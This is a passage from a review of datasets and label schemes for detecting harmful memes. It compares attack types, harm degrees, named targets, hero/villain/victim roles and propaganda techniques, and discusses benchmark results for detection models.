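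A likely explanation is that a model can already roughly apply the label "misogynous" but needs examples to learn where these annotators separated stereotypes from objectification. However, when Gavit and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language models directly, by training small add-on layers, the best score for types was 27.83, worse than prompting. Newer models would probably do better on both questions.

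### One label or several?

Multi-label schemes assume that a meme often attacks in more than one way. The relabelled Hateful Memes offer little support for this. The 3,007 hateful training memes have 3,412 category labels and 3,315 attack labels between them:

$$\frac{3412}{3007} \approx 1.13 \qquad\qquad \frac{3315}{3007} \approx 1.10$$

If every meme has at least one attack label, at most 308 of them (10%) have two or more. Making the moderators choose a single attack type would then have removed 308 of the 3,315 labels, or 9%, which is a small loss in exchange for a simpler question. Recording the attack type would still be useful, since even one type per meme separates a call for violence from an insult.

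However, the majority vote may have hidden some of the overlap. Suppose all three moderators mark the corridor meme as exclusion, and one adds contempt, another inferiority and the third mocking. Each saw two kinds of attack, but only exclusion has a majority, so the meme gets one label. If each had chosen a single, different type, the meme would have had no label. If any memes were left unlabelled in this way, more than 308 others could have two labels.

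MAMI also used a majority of three annotators, but its types overlap far more. Misogynous memes average 1.45 type labels in the training set and 1.99 in the test set. Muti and colleagues found that 388 of the 500 misogynous test memes have at least two types, and 243 have both stereotype and objectification. Broad categories about one group seem to overlap more than narrow ones. A joke that equates a woman with a kitchen appliance is both a stereotype and an objectification, so it would be arbitrary to make an annotator choose one.

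But the categories can't explain why the test memes have so many more labels than the training memes. In the training set, only 37% of misogynous memes have two or more types, and 248 have none. The definitions were the same, so the gap must come from which memes went into each set or from how people labelled them. The increase is smaller in AHA-Memes, where 9.9% of training memes and 21.4% of test memes have more than one label. Kmainasi and colleagues link this increase to the use of three annotators for the test memes.

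The number of labels per meme therefore depends partly on the procedure. A detector that learns from MAMI's training set that a misogynous meme usually has a single type will tend to give the test memes too few labels. The figure of 1.1 for Hateful Memes is also not a good reason for a dataset builder to forbid second labels. Allowing them has little downside if annotators seldom use them, and in MAMI annotators used them often.

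### Harm that is not hate

The labels for Hateful Memes and MAMI classify attacks on protected groups. Pramanick and colleagues objected that these labels leave out most of the damage a meme can do, and built HarMeme, a set of 3,544 memes about Covid-19, around the wider idea of harm. They later added a set about American politics, and *MOMENTA* (Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) calls the two sets Harm-C and Harm-P. The table shows how many memes have each degree of harm and each kind of target.

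| Label | Harm-C (Covid-19) | Harm-P (US politics) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 2,295 | 1,807 |
| Partially harmful | 1,036 | 1,487 |
| Very harmful | 213 | 258 |
| Target: individual | 582 | 963 |
| Target: organisation | 75 | 536 |
| Target: community | 327 | 125 |
| Target: society | 265 | 82 |

These counts support the objection. Communities are the target of 26% of the harmful memes about Covid-19 and 7% of those about politics. Most of the others target a politician, a party or another organisation, and even a perfect hate detector would not flag them. These shares are only a rough guide, because a meme can attack an individual for her race, and "community" also covers professional and political groups that hate-speech rules don't protect.

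"Society" is an odd item on the list. Annotators used it for memes that promote conspiracies or hate crimes, and the typical words in this group include "vaccine", "alcohol" and "temperatures". Many of these memes are probably false health advice, which attacks nobody but could harm the people who believe it.

The wide definition covers a lot of ordinary satire. The annotators' guidelines count mockery of a person or an idea as harm, along with disrespect for a political ideology. Over half of the harmful political memes target an individual, usually somebody famous. Most platforms would want to leave up jokes about a president, so they can't remove every meme labelled "harmful". The target labels make the definition more useful, since a platform could review the memes about communities and ignore those about individuals. But "individual" covers both a president and a bullied teenager, so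 the platform would still need somebody to tell them apart.

Pramanick and colleagues built a system, also called MOMENTA, to detect harm and its target together. It uses CLIP to turn the picture and the caption into numerical representations. Google's image software finds faces and objects in the picture and suggests tags for its context, such as "US election". The network learns how much weight to give each of these, combines them with the CLIP representations, and predicts how harmful the meme is and what kind of target it has. During training, mistakes about the target count only when the meme is harmful. The context helps a good deal. In judging whether Covid-19 memes were harmful, CLIP alone was right 74.2% of the time and the full system 83.8%.

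Pramanick and colleagues also hired linguists to label the test memes, which gives a human score to compare against:

| Test set and question | MOMENTA: accuracy (%) | MOMENTA: macro-F1 | People: accuracy (%) | People: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19: harmful or not | 83.82 | 82.80 | 90.68 | 83.55 |
| Covid-19: three degrees | 77.10 | 54.74 | 86.10 | 65.10 |
| Covid-19: kind of target | 77.95 | 69.65 | 87.55 | 82.01 |
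| Politics: harmful or not | 89.84 | 88.26 | 94.40 | 88.47 |
| Politics: three degrees | 87.14 | 66.66 | 92.12 | 70.35 |
| Politics: kind of target | 78.54 | 68.83 | 90.58 | 72.68 |

The system was less accurate than the linguists on every question, and the gap was widest for identifying the kind of target in political memes. Target classification also transferred badly between topics. When Pramanick and colleagues trained MOMENTA on Covid-19 memes and tested it on political ones, its macro-F1 was 8 points lower for harm and 10 points lower for the target than when they trained it on political memes. In the other direction, it was 7 points lower for harm and 11 points lower for the target.

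The vocabulary may explain this. In the Covid-19 set, the words most typical of memes about communities are "China", "Chinese", "virus" and "Wuhan". A model can classify many of these memes correctly by linking the words with the label, without working out whom the meme attacks, but this doesn't help with a meme about an election. Similarly, Pramanick and colleagues found that Donald Trump's face had contributed to an earlier model's mistake in labelling a harmless meme very harmful.

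### What happened to "very harmful"

Few researchers have kept HarMeme's three degrees of harm. Pramanick and colleagues, who created the dataset, first merged "partially harmful" and "very harmful" in their experiments, then tried all three classes. Much later work, including Mei and colleagues' comparison of six datasets, uses HarMeme only with the labels "harmful" and "harmless".

Only 6% of the Covid-19 memes are very harmful, and the test set has 21 of them. One more or one fewer correct answer changes the recall for that class by nearly five percentage points, and the class counts for a third of the macro-F1, so a difference of a few points between two systems could easily be luck.

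More examples might not be enough, because people struggle with the distinction too. When the linguists labelling the Covid-19 test set had to use three degrees of harm instead of two, their accuracy fell from 90.68% to 86.10%, while their macro-F1 fell by more than 18 points. Macro-F1 gives rare classes equal weight, so its larger drop suggests that many of their mistakes involved the very harmful memes. The original annotators had the same difficulty. Pramanick and colleagues describe memes that two people labelled partially harmful and a third labelled very harmful.

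Under the guidelines, annotators judged the degree of harm from the meme's context and meaning, which leaves a lot to individual judgement. Severity can refer to how vicious a meme is, how many people it could hurt or how likely it is to hurt them. The corridor meme is mildly worded but could spread resentment of immigrants very widely. An annotator who judges by the wording would choose a lower degree than one who judges by the consequences, even if both understand the meme the same way.

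Merging the classes is a reasonable response to these problems, but it discards information about severity that moderators need. If they can't review everything, they should see the worst memes first. A detector's confidence that a meme is harmful is a poor substitute for severity, because it may be higher for a crude insult than for a veiled threat.

Labels for the kind of harm may do this job better than a scale. It is easier to say whether a meme calls for violence than whether it is "very" harmful, and a platform can then decide for itself to review calls for violence first. There are also more examples to learn from, with 953 violent memes in MAMI's training set compared with 182 very harmful ones in HarMeme's.

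### Labels for memes that are not hateful

The schemes described so far give finer labels only to memes that annotators found hateful, misogynous or harmful. AHA-Memes also labels the remaining memes, using humor, sarcasm and "other". Sarcasm here means irony about institutions or everyday behaviour, such as a joke about inflation. Of the 3,150 memes that are not hateful, 1,393 have the sarcasm label and 1,331 the humor label, and some have both.

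This kind of labelling need not be expensive. Kmainasi and colleagues used Google's Gemma 3 model to roughly classify 71,000 memes, then chose 5,000 of them and paid an annotation company about $4,000 to label them. That is about 80 cents a meme for a binary label and at least one finer label. However, hateful memes that Gemma missed may have been less likely to be chosen.

Kmainasi and colleagues criticise binary labels for not showing who is under attack, but the human annotations in their dataset, AHA-Memes, don't record this either. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, labelled the targeted group, and nobody has checked those labels by hand. If the corridor meme were in the dataset, an annotator could mark it as exclusion, but only the model would record that it was about immigrants.

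Alam, Biswas and colleagues (2026) explain the reason for dividing up the harmless memes in *ArGuard Shared Task*, which describes a competition built on this dataset. They write that most Arabic datasets offer little insight into how attacks work, or into why a meme that is not hateful may still contain mockery or sarcasm. They also report that the remaining errors on the yes-or-no question mostly confuse hateful mocking with innocent humor and sarcasm, and that the right answer depends on whom the joke is about.

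Binary results don't show which kinds of memes a system misclassifies. Khelili and Abdeli (2026) report in *SZED at ArGuard Shared Tasks* that their system missed 44 of 148 hateful memes and wrongly flagged 59 of the other 352. With the finer labels, researchers can count how many of those 59 were sarcasm.

The finer labels are hard for models to predict. The table below gives macro-F1 for the hateful-or-not question and for the ten finer labels (seven attack types, humor, sarcasm and "other").

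| System | Test memes | Hateful or not | Ten finer labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no training examples (Kmainasi and colleagues) | 1,000 | 0.628 | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no training examples (Kmainasi and colleagues) | 1,000 | 0.711 | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned (Kmainasi and colleagues) | 1,000 | 0.768 | 0.334 |
| iMak AI Lab (Alam and colleagues) | 500 | 0.823 | 0.390 |
| Ahmed Younis (Alam and colleagues) | 500 | 0.789 | 0.419 |

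The last two won the competition's two tasks. iMak AI Lab averaged 22 models, most of them versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model. Younis averaged eight copies of one model trained on both questions together. The competition used half of the AHA-Memes test set and let teams train on the other half, so the lower rows are not directly comparable with the upper ones.

Rare labels account for some of the low scores. Exclusion has only three memes in the competition's test set, yet it counts for a tenth of the macro-F1. Even if Younis's system scored zero on Exclusion, its average F1 over the other nine labels would be 0.466, which is still poor. Its micro-averaged F1 was only 0.576.

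The list of labels isn't settled either. ArGuard's *Task A (Task 1)* page announced several labels, including stereotyping, extremism, threats and insults, that aren't among the ten the organisers finally used. Some of these would have overlapped heavily with existing labels, as threats do with incitement.

The conditional design also restricts the humor label to memes that are not hateful, although plenty of hateful memes are meant to be funny. Gemini 2.5 Pro, choosing freely from the ten labels, marked 728 of the 1,000 test memes as humor and 465 as mocking. At least 193 memes therefore received both labels, a combination that the annotators could not use. Some of the model's labels were surely wrong, since annotators marked only 332 memes as humor and 211 as mocking. But when the model marked a hateful joke as both mocking and humor, the humor label was counted as an error.

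In the conditional design, an error in the binary label can also cause errors in the types. Muti and colleagues' MAMI system deleted all the types whenever a separate model classified a meme as not misogynous. They tried two versions of that model. The version that was better at detecting misogyny, with a macro-F1 of 0.727 instead of 0.703, lowered the score for types from 0.710 to 0.588 because it deleted types that the other part of the system had predicted correctly.

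PrideMM, a dataset of 5,063 memes about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement introduced in *MemeCLIP* (Shah, Shiwakoti and colleagues, 2024), avoids most of this by using separate labels. Annotators decide for every meme whether it is hateful, whether it supports, opposes or is neutral towards the movement, and whether it is meant to be funny. They label a target only for hateful memes. A researcher can therefore count the hateful jokes, or check whether a detector wrongly flags supportive memes that use hostile words ironically. And when two annotators disagree about whether a meme is hateful, they can still agree that it opposes the movement and is a joke.

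## The case for labelling targets, heroes, villains and victims

Sharma, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Findings of the CONSTRAINT 2022 Shared Task*, describe a meme that compares Abraham Lincoln, John F. Kennedy, Barack Obama and Donald Trump. It presents Lincoln, Kennedy and Obama as heroes and Trump as a villain. Pramanick and colleagues' scheme allows one kind of target per meme, so it can record only that the meme attacks "an individual", not which president it attacks or that it praises the other three.

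Entity-level labelling fixes this by giving each entity its own label. It also names the entities, so a platform can tell an attack on a president from one on a bullied teenager. But a person or software must first identify the entities the meme involves.

### Two meanings of "victim"

Datasets use "victim" in two senses. In *DISARM* the victim is whoever the meme harms, while in HVVMemes, Sharma and colleagues' dataset, it is whoever the meme's author portrays as suffering because of somebody else. The two papers came out in the same year and share several authors, so the difference is easy to miss.

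Another meme in HVVMemes presents the Republican Party as uncaring towards women, the poor and minorities. The party is the villain, the groups it neglects are the victims, and if the meme harms anybody, it harms the party. The corridor meme ("They get treated first. We wait.") follows the same pattern, with immigrants as both villain and target. Sharma and colleagues expect this pattern to be common, because people who want to spread hatred of a minority or defame a politician will depict their target as a villain. A moderator who wanted to protect minorities and searched for memes with a minority as "victim" would therefore mostly find memes that take the minority's side.

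Targets and villains aren't always the same, though. A mild joke about a politician's hypocrisy has a villain but may harm nobody. Fersini and colleagues' memes of bruised women attack the woman, but a literal-minded annotator could label her a victim because she is suffering at somebody else's hands. Harm can also spread beyond the main target. *DISARM* includes a meme that portrays Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as biased against Canadians and in favour of alleged killings by Muslims. According to the paper, the meme harms Trudeau directly and Canadians and Muslims indirectly.

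A dataset that records only roles therefore can't replace one that records targets, or the other way round.

### Whom does the meme harm?

*DISARM* started from Harm-P, Pramanick and colleagues' collection of memes about American politics, and replaced its four broad kinds of target with named ones. For each meme, annotators listed the entities it refers to and decided which of them it harms. One meme accuses the Clintons of getting their relatives into government jobs. The annotators listed Bill Clinton, Hillary Clinton, Democrats, Donald Trump and the White House, and marked only the Clintons and Democrats as targets.

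The named targets show that little of this dataset concerns vulnerable groups. Joe Biden is a harmful target 333 times, Donald Trump 285 times and the Democratic Party 184 times. Mexicans are the most frequently targeted community, at 11 times, followed by Black people and Muslims at 7 each. That leaves very few memes for training a detector of attacks on minorities.

Each item in the finished dataset pairs a meme with one entity. The meme harms the entity in 1,594 of the 4,446 pairs. For every harmful pair in the training set, the researchers added two harmless ones, choosing entities that the meme does not target but whose names resemble words in its caption. The added pairs work rather like Kiela and colleagues' benign confounders, except that the picture and caption stay the same while the entity changes. A detector therefore can't succeed just by recognising nasty memes.

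The DISARM model judges one pair at a time. It runs a web search for the meme's caption and takes the title and first paragraph of the top result as background. CLIP converts the background and the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), and BERT, an older language model from Google, does the same for the caption together with the entity's name. The model then merges the vectors and decides whether the meme harms the entity. To merge two vectors $x$ and $y$, it computes

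$$f = P^{\top}\tanh(U^{\top}x \circ V^{\top}y) + b$$

Here $U$ and $V$ reduce the two vectors to 256 numbers each, and $\circ$ multiplies the results position by position. Tanh squeezes each product into the range from −1 to 1, $P$ expands the result to 512 numbers, and $b$ is a constant. The model learns $U$, $V$, $P$ and $b$ during training. Because of the multiplication, a large number in one vector has little effect if the matching number in the other is small. This suits memes, where a harmless name and a harmless picture can combine into an insult. In a simpler version of the model that used only the entity, the background and the picture, multiplying the vectors instead of placing them end to end raised macro-F1 from 0.74 to 0.78.

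The test had three parts, depending on whether the model had met the entity in training.

| Entities in the test | Harmful and harmless pairs | DISARM, macro-F1 | Best rival, macro-F1 | DISARM, precision on harmful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 316 and 296 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Seen, but never as a target | 27 and 94 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Never seen | 16 and 76 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

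On familiar entities, the best rival was a model that received only the picture. It had no way of knowing which entity the question was about, and it still came within about two points of DISARM. This part of the test is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can pick the right target out of several. (Its numbers don't quite fit together either. DISARM's recalls of 0.86 on harmful pairs and 0.81 on harmless ones imply an accuracy of about 84%, but the accuracy in the same table is 78%.)

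The unfamiliar entities are a better test, and the picture-only model did much worse on them, with scores of 0.48 and 0.40. DISARM's lead there is large but is based on few examples. It found about 11 of the 16 harmful pairs with new entities, but nearly two out of three of the pairs it labelled harmful were not. Platforms would often have to handle unfamiliar entities, since new people become targets all the time.

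Some targets are difficult even to list. DISARM missed a meme aimed at Kamala Harris as a person of colour because the web search returned a passage about Joe Biden watching the vice-presidential debate. To list the entities for the test set, the researchers used software that finds names in captions and recognises faces. In the corridor meme, the caption names nobody and the patients aren't famous, so such software would probably find no entities. The detector would then not check whether the meme harms immigrants.

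### Hero, villain, victim or other

Sharma and colleagues built HVVMemes from 6,933 memes about Covid-19 and American politics, nearly all of the HarMeme dataset. Annotators took a list of entities found by software, added any it had missed, and gave each entity a role. A later competition used the same roles. The rules on CheckThat! Lab's *Task 4* page define a hero as an entity shown in a positive light and glorified for its actions, and a villain as one shown in a negative light, for instance as wicked, cruel or hypocritical. Any entity that is not a hero, villain or victim is "other".

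Annotators had to judge all of this from the perspective of the meme's author. An annotator who admires Trump must still label him a villain in the meme about the four presidents. Without this rule, the labels would partly record the annotators' own politics. But annotators rarely know who made a meme or whether that person was being ironic, so they have to guess the author's perspective from the meme itself. Annotators found roles much harder to agree on than entities.

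The guidelines deal with doubtful cases by sending them to "other". An annotator should choose it when a meme is ambiguous or when an entity has several possible interpretations. This helps to explain why "other" is by far the most common role:

| Role | Covid-19 | US politics | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 3,065 | 3,242 | 6,307 | 62% |
| Villain | 747 | 1,641 | 2,388 | 24% |
| Victim | 407 | 544 | 951 | 9% |
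| Hero | 200 | 288 | 488 | 5% |

Sharma and colleagues consider these proportions realistic, since most memes are humorous and refer to people neutrally. But "other" includes both entities that the meme's author has no strong view of and entities whose portrayal the annotators couldn't determine. The label therefore doesn't separate neutral references, which a platform could safely ignore, from unclear ones that may include veiled attacks.

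"Villain" is also very broad, because it covers anyone a meme puts in a negative light. One meme in the dataset mocks Jill Stein and the Green Party as villains for allegedly taking money from the rich, which fits the ordinary meaning of the word. But under this definition, a meme that calls a politician stupid has a villain too. The guidelines told annotators to think in terms of negative, neutral and positive sentiment. In practice, the scheme is close to a sentiment label for each entity, with an extra category for victims.

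Even so, a sentiment label for each entity shows whom a meme is hostile towards, which a label for the whole meme does not. The Republican Party meme mentions minorities and is hostile in tone, so a detector that reacts to this combination could wrongly flag it as an attack on minorities. The role labels show that the hostility is aimed at somebody else.

### The 2022 competition and after

HVVMemes was the basis of a competition at CONSTRAINT 2022, a workshop on hostile posts. Of the 105 registered participants, nine made official submissions. They received a list of entities with each test meme and only had to predict the roles, so they avoided DISARM's difficulty with finding targets. The official measure was macro-F1, so the 49 heroes in the test set together counted as much as the 667 entities labelled "other".

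The best macro-F1 was 58.67 out of 100. A system that always answered "other" would have been right 62% of the time but had a macro-F1 of only 19. The two weakest submissions scored about 24, barely above that baseline.

The winning team combined two language models with a model for pictures and another for pictures and text together. It also used software to recognise celebrities and to split memes that contain several pictures. It finished only 3.4 points ahead of the third-placed system, which scored 55.24 without using the pictures. Singh, Maladry and Lefever (2022) built that third-placed system by combining language models with signals for irony and for the sentiment a text implies towards each entity.

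The pictures may still matter to the roles. Annotators had added entities that appear only in the picture, so the list gave the text-only system some visual information. The image models of 2022 were also weak at interpreting memes. Public figures tend to keep the same roles from one meme to the next, and a language model can learn those roles from names and captions. Sharma and colleagues report that in the Covid-19 memes Donald Trump and China appear almost equally often as "villain" and "other". A system that learned to choose between those two answers for Trump would often be right, but it would fail on a meme that made him a hero.

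In 2023 a group that included several of the competition's organisers built a model that adds background on each entity to the meme's picture and text. It outperformed the best system they compared it with by a modest 4%.

Interest among competitors then faded. CheckThat!, a yearly set of competitions on fact-checking and related problems, repeated the role task in 2024, reusing the earlier memes and adding 500 new test items in Bulgarian, English and a mixture of Hindi and English. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab* (Barrón-Cedeño, Alam and colleagues, 2024) reports that 46 teams took part in that year's competitions but none attempted the role task. The organisers released the data anyway. Work on roles continued elsewhere, for example in *Analyzing the semantic roles in Bangladeshi memes*, which combines role labels with explanations of the humour.

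In *Decoding Memes*, Sharma and Chakraborty (2025) tested a wide range of models on the extended data without first training them on the task. The larger models, including Qwen2.5-VL, did noticeably better than the smaller ones, but none could identify victims reliably. Prompts that combined structured instructions with role definitions gave small, consistent improvements. Models may struggle with victims because they have to infer that another party, which the meme may not mention, has wronged somebody, whereas to identify a villain they only have to detect hostility towards that person.

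Sharma and Chakraborty also compared the wording of real memes with hateful content researchers had composed for datasets. The real memes were subtler and depended more on culture and context than the composed content, which had explicit, repetitive markers. This is another reason to expect detectors that do well on reconstructed memes to struggle with real ones.

### Nine roles instead of three

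Bollici and colleagues object that hero, villain and victim are all moral judgements. Memes also mock people as stupid, ugly or unsuccessful, and IRON-Meme has roles for each of these:

| Dimension | Positive roles | Negative role |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | hero, victim | villain |
| Intellectual | sage | fool |
| Physical | charmer | monster |
| Power | winner | loser |

Victims count as positive, despite their weak position, because the author sympathises with them. This avoids the problem with the bruised woman, since a meme that mocks her doesn't present her as an innocent person in need of rescue.

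The ingroup and outgroup labels record which side the author is on. In one example, a climate change denier asks an activist a question that the activist can't answer. The denier is labelled as ingroup and a sage, and the activist as outgroup and a fool. The meme presents nobody as wicked or wronged, so with only the three older roles an annotator would have to choose between "villain" and "other" for the activist. Neither label would record the accusation of stupidity, which is the meme's point. Side and role need separate labels because people also make memes about their own failures, in which the ingroup is the loser.

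IRON-Meme assigns roles to 38 social identities, including "women", "Republican", "climate activist" and "conspiracy theorist", whereas HVVMemes assigns them to named entities. A fixed list makes it possible to count how often memes portray women as losers, which is difficult when each meme names different entities. But the list omits some groups, including immigrants. An annotator could label "we" in the corridor meme as "citizens", but would have to use "people of color" or "national identity" for the immigrants, and the meme may not support either.

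The 1,110 memes come from HVVMemes, Fersini and colleagues' collection of misogynous memes, two other datasets and three Reddit communities. Bollici and colleagues kept only memes built on established templates, such as the picture of Batman slapping Robin, because they reasoned that a known template makes a meme's purpose less ambiguous. An ordinary photograph with a new caption, like the corridor meme, would probably have been excluded. The final set uses 348 templates. Three students labelled every meme, and the team dropped those on which no two students agreed.

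In the labelled memes, women appear most often as losers (45.5% of their roles), men as victims (35.4%) and climate activists as sages (56.9%). Bollici and colleagues warn that these figures reflect where the memes came from more than memes in general. Of the 140 times that women appear as losers, 136 come from the misogyny collection. In memes from r/TrollXChromosomes, a Reddit community with a feminist focus, women are victims 79% of the time and never losers. Similarly, climate activists are shown favourably because nearly all of the climate memes come from sources that favour climate action.

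The same caution applies to training a detector on such data. If women nearly always appear as losers in one source and as victims in another, a model can label many roles correctly by recognising the source's style.

### What models make of the roles

Bollici and colleagues tested nine vision-language models without any training examples. The models first chose the identities, then the side and then the roles. At each step they received the correct answers from the previous step, so an early mistake couldn't affect later scores. The table gives macro-F1, with a baseline of random guesses weighted by how common each label is.

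| Model | Identity | Ingroup or outgroup | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 11.45 | 64.94 | 21.09 |
| Gemini-3.6 Flash | 51.99 | 93.20 | 64.14 |
| Kimi-K3 | 52.78 | 92.61 | 57.88 |
| GLM-4.1V | 38.60 | 79.61 | 46.55 |
| Qwen3-VL, reasoning version | 43.42 | 77.93 | 45.51 |
| Qwen3-VL, standard version | 36.35 | 77.05 | 41.74 |
| Pixtral-12B | 35.58 | 77.98 | 40.60 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 13.07 | 77.10 | 34.44 |
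| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.41 | 72.78 | 23.52 |
| Molmo-7B | 5.80 | 71.08 | 11.70 |

Most of the models do better on the author's side than on anything else, but random guessing already scores 65 there, so a score in the seventies is unimpressive. Only Gemini and Kimi, the two strongest models, are clearly reliable. They also lead on roles by more than 11 points. Molmo's scores partly reflect formatting, because more than half of its answers to the first question were in a form the scoring software couldn't read.

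Across all nine models, F1 was 62.4 for villains and 27.2 for heroes. Rarity is one likely reason, because the dataset has 362 villains and only 46 heroes. But it can't be the only one, because F1 for losers was 33.8 even though the dataset has 257 of them. Loser and fool are easy to confuse, since a meme about somebody's failures often implies that they are also stupid.

When Gemini mistook one role for another, it usually still classified the portrayal correctly as flattering or unflattering. According to the main text of Bollici and colleagues, it tended to label the different negative roles "villain", but an appendix gives "fool" as the main catch-all. Either way, the model is much better at detecting hostility than at identifying its kind. That weakens the practical case for nine roles, because the models fail to make the finer distinctions.

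Other errors are more serious. Gemini sometimes swapped the roles of two opponents, which reverses the meme's message. A similar error occurred 190 times across the nine models, when a model chose the identity "misogynist/male supremacist" where the annotators had chosen "women". The models may have detected that a meme was misogynous and named the attitude rather than the people the meme was about. A moderation system that made this error would report that a meme attacking women was about misogynists.

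Bollici and colleagues expected models to do better if given information about how people normally use a template. They gave Gemini descriptions from Know Your Meme, a website that documents memes, and its macro-F1 for roles fell from 65.2 to 61.9. In one meme, a climate activist speaks through Batman, who is slapping Robin. Gemini correctly labelled the activist a sage, but when given a description of the slap, it changed the label to fool and loser. People usually use another template to give sexual advice, and its description led Gemini to assign the role of sage in a meme that demeans a woman.

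Background knowledge helped in other studies, including *DISARM* and the KID system for hateful memes. The difference may be that KID's notes describe the particular meme, while Know Your Meme mostly covers where a template came from. People also often reuse templates for new purposes, so a description of a template's usual purpose can mislead.

The team also compared Gemini with five people who had no training in the scheme. On 214 memes, Gemini and the people had to choose the identities themselves before assigning sides and roles.

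| Macro-F1 on 214 memes | Gemini-3.6 Flash | Untrained people |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 46.15 | 35.86 |
| Ingroup or outgroup | 78.87 | 75.30 |
| Role | 50.99 | 36.97 |
| Average | 58.67 | 49.38 |

The average of 58.67 happens to equal the winning score at CONSTRAINT 2022. The earlier score was for classifying entities the organisers had already listed into four roles, while this one averages three different tasks.

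Gemini scored higher than the people mainly because it gave more answers. Its recall for roles was 71.64, compared with 42.77 for the people, who often left a role blank. Answers were also scored against the labels of three students who had worked with a detailed codebook for three months. The comparison shows that Gemini can apply this scheme better than people who are new to it, which would help a researcher who wants to label a million memes, but it is weaker evidence that Gemini understands memes better than people do.

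Gemini also scored well below its results in the main test, where it received the correct identities. Its macro-F1 for roles was 51 instead of 64. The two sets of memes differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much accuracy the method loses when the model has to work out who is in the meme. A real moderation system would always have to do this. Bollici and colleagues do not authorise the use of their benchmark for automated moderation and intend it for research on storytelling in political memes.

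### Tying the target to a phrase and a place in the picture

A moderator told that a meme attacks Muslims still has to check whether it does. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmTrace*, make checking easier by asking for evidence. Their dataset, Meme3W, has 10,662 memes from four existing collections, including Hateful Memes and PrideMM. For each of the 4,418 harmful memes, it records the target's category, the specific person or group, the words in the caption that refer to the target, and a box around the target in the picture. Either of the last two is left empty if the target doesn't appear in that part of the meme.

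Annotators again judged from the author's perspective, but they looked for the target rather than for roles. Their guidelines include a warning not to choose whoever is most prominent. A meme's author might show a terrorist in order to attack Muslims in general. The target is then Muslims, so a system that simply boxes the most noticeable face would identify the wrong target.

To save work, three AI models drafted labels for every meme. Two people then revised the drafts independently, and a third person reviewed any disagreements. Drafts can bias the people who edit them, so the team had annotators label 200 memes without seeing the drafts. Their labels matched the final ones well, with an average agreement of 0.83 across the four fields, but the drafts may still have had some influence on the final labels.

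Li and colleagues then measured how often a model gets the entire record right:

$$\text{Joint Record Accuracy} = \frac{\text{harmful memes with every field correct}}{\text{all harmful memes}}$$

The category must match exactly, but the target's name and the caption phrase may differ slightly in wording. The overlap between the model's box and the correct one must be at least half of the total area they cover together. Where the correct record has an empty field, the model must leave it empty too.

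| Model | Harmful or not, accuracy (%) | Joint Record Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 71.97 | 6.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.75 | 17.58 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.92 | 28.31 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.27 | 38.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.88 | 47.95 |
| ExPO-HM, retrained for this task | 78.93 | 48.86 |
| HarmTrace, based on Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.15 | 52.51 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the first covers all the test memes and the second only the harmful ones. The full-record score will also be low even when each field is fairly accurate, because every field has to be right. A model that got each of four fields right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, would complete only 41% of the records. Still, the first five models differ by about six points on the yes-or-no question and by 41 points on the full record. InternVL3-8B and Gemini, for example, do almost equally well on the yes-or-no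 question but not at identifying whom the meme attacks.

Gemini may have had an advantage because it was one of the three models that drafted the labels. But GPT-5.2 also helped draft them and scored far lower, so this can't fully explain Gemini's higher score.

HarmTrace is a method for training a smaller model to fill in the record. Training on worked examples normally gives every word equal weight, so the target's name has little effect when the answer is long. HarmTrace gives the name ten times the usual weight. It then has the model write eight answers to each meme and rewards the better ones. It rewards the yes-or-no verdict and the target fields separately, and rewards the target fields only when the meme is harmful and the model has labelled it harmful.

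Ordinary reward methods compare the answers only with each other, so they reinforce the best answer even when all of them are bad. Suppose two answers score 0.2 and 0.4 out of 1 for the target fields. Their mean is 0.3 and their standard deviation is 0.1, so the second answer is one standard deviation above average, and training makes the model more likely to repeat it although most of it is wrong. HarmTrace adds an imaginary perfect answer with a reward of 1. This raises the mean to 0.53 and the standard deviation to 0.34, which puts the second answer 0.39 standard deviations below average. Training then makes both answers less likely, though the effect is weaker for the better one.

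Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on worked examples with the new labels, which raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 17.58% to 43.15%. The extra weight on names brought it to 45.89%, a standard reward method to 49.09%, and HarmTrace's two changes to the rewards to 52.51%. The 95% confidence interval for that last gain of 3.4 points, measured on the test set's 438 harmful memes, runs from 0.2 to 6.9 points. HarmTrace was also slightly worse than the standard reward method on memes about religion and health. The labels therefore seem to matter more than the special training method.

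Meme3W leaves out some of the hardest memes. Li and colleagues excluded any meme that independently attacks targets in more than one category, such as a religion and a gender, because each record can hold only one category.

The corridor meme would fit better here than in most of the earlier schemes. Its category would be "group background", which explicitly includes immigration status, and its target would be "immigrants". The annotator could enter "They" as the phrase, if they accept a pronoun, and would leave the box empty unless the photograph shows the people who supposedly get treated first. But the record has no field for the type of attack, so a meme that showed the same corridor and called for violence against immigrants could have the same category and target.

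## The case for labelling propaganda techniques

Labels for propaganda techniques, unlike the records in Meme3W, describe how a meme tries to persuade its viewers, whether or not it attacks anybody. Dimitrov and colleagues labelled 950 memes using a set of 22 such techniques and deliberately did not judge whether any of the memes was propaganda.

### Why leave the verdict out?

Dimitrov and colleagues define propaganda as having an aim, so whether a meme is propaganda can depend on why it was posted. Suppose a patient posts the corridor meme ("They get treated first. We wait.") after six hours in a waiting room, and an anti-immigration party posts the same image as part of a campaign. Only the party's copy is clearly propaganda, but an annotator who sees only the image can't tell who posted it.

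The techniques, by contrast, are visible in the meme. Dimitrov and colleagues describe them as shortcuts in an argument that play on emotions or use logical fallacies instead of giving reasons. Both copies of the corridor meme blame one group for a long queue, so both get the label "causal oversimplification". A meme can use a technique without being propaganda. Dimitrov and colleagues offer the labels to help moderators and journalists, who can investigate who posted a meme and why.

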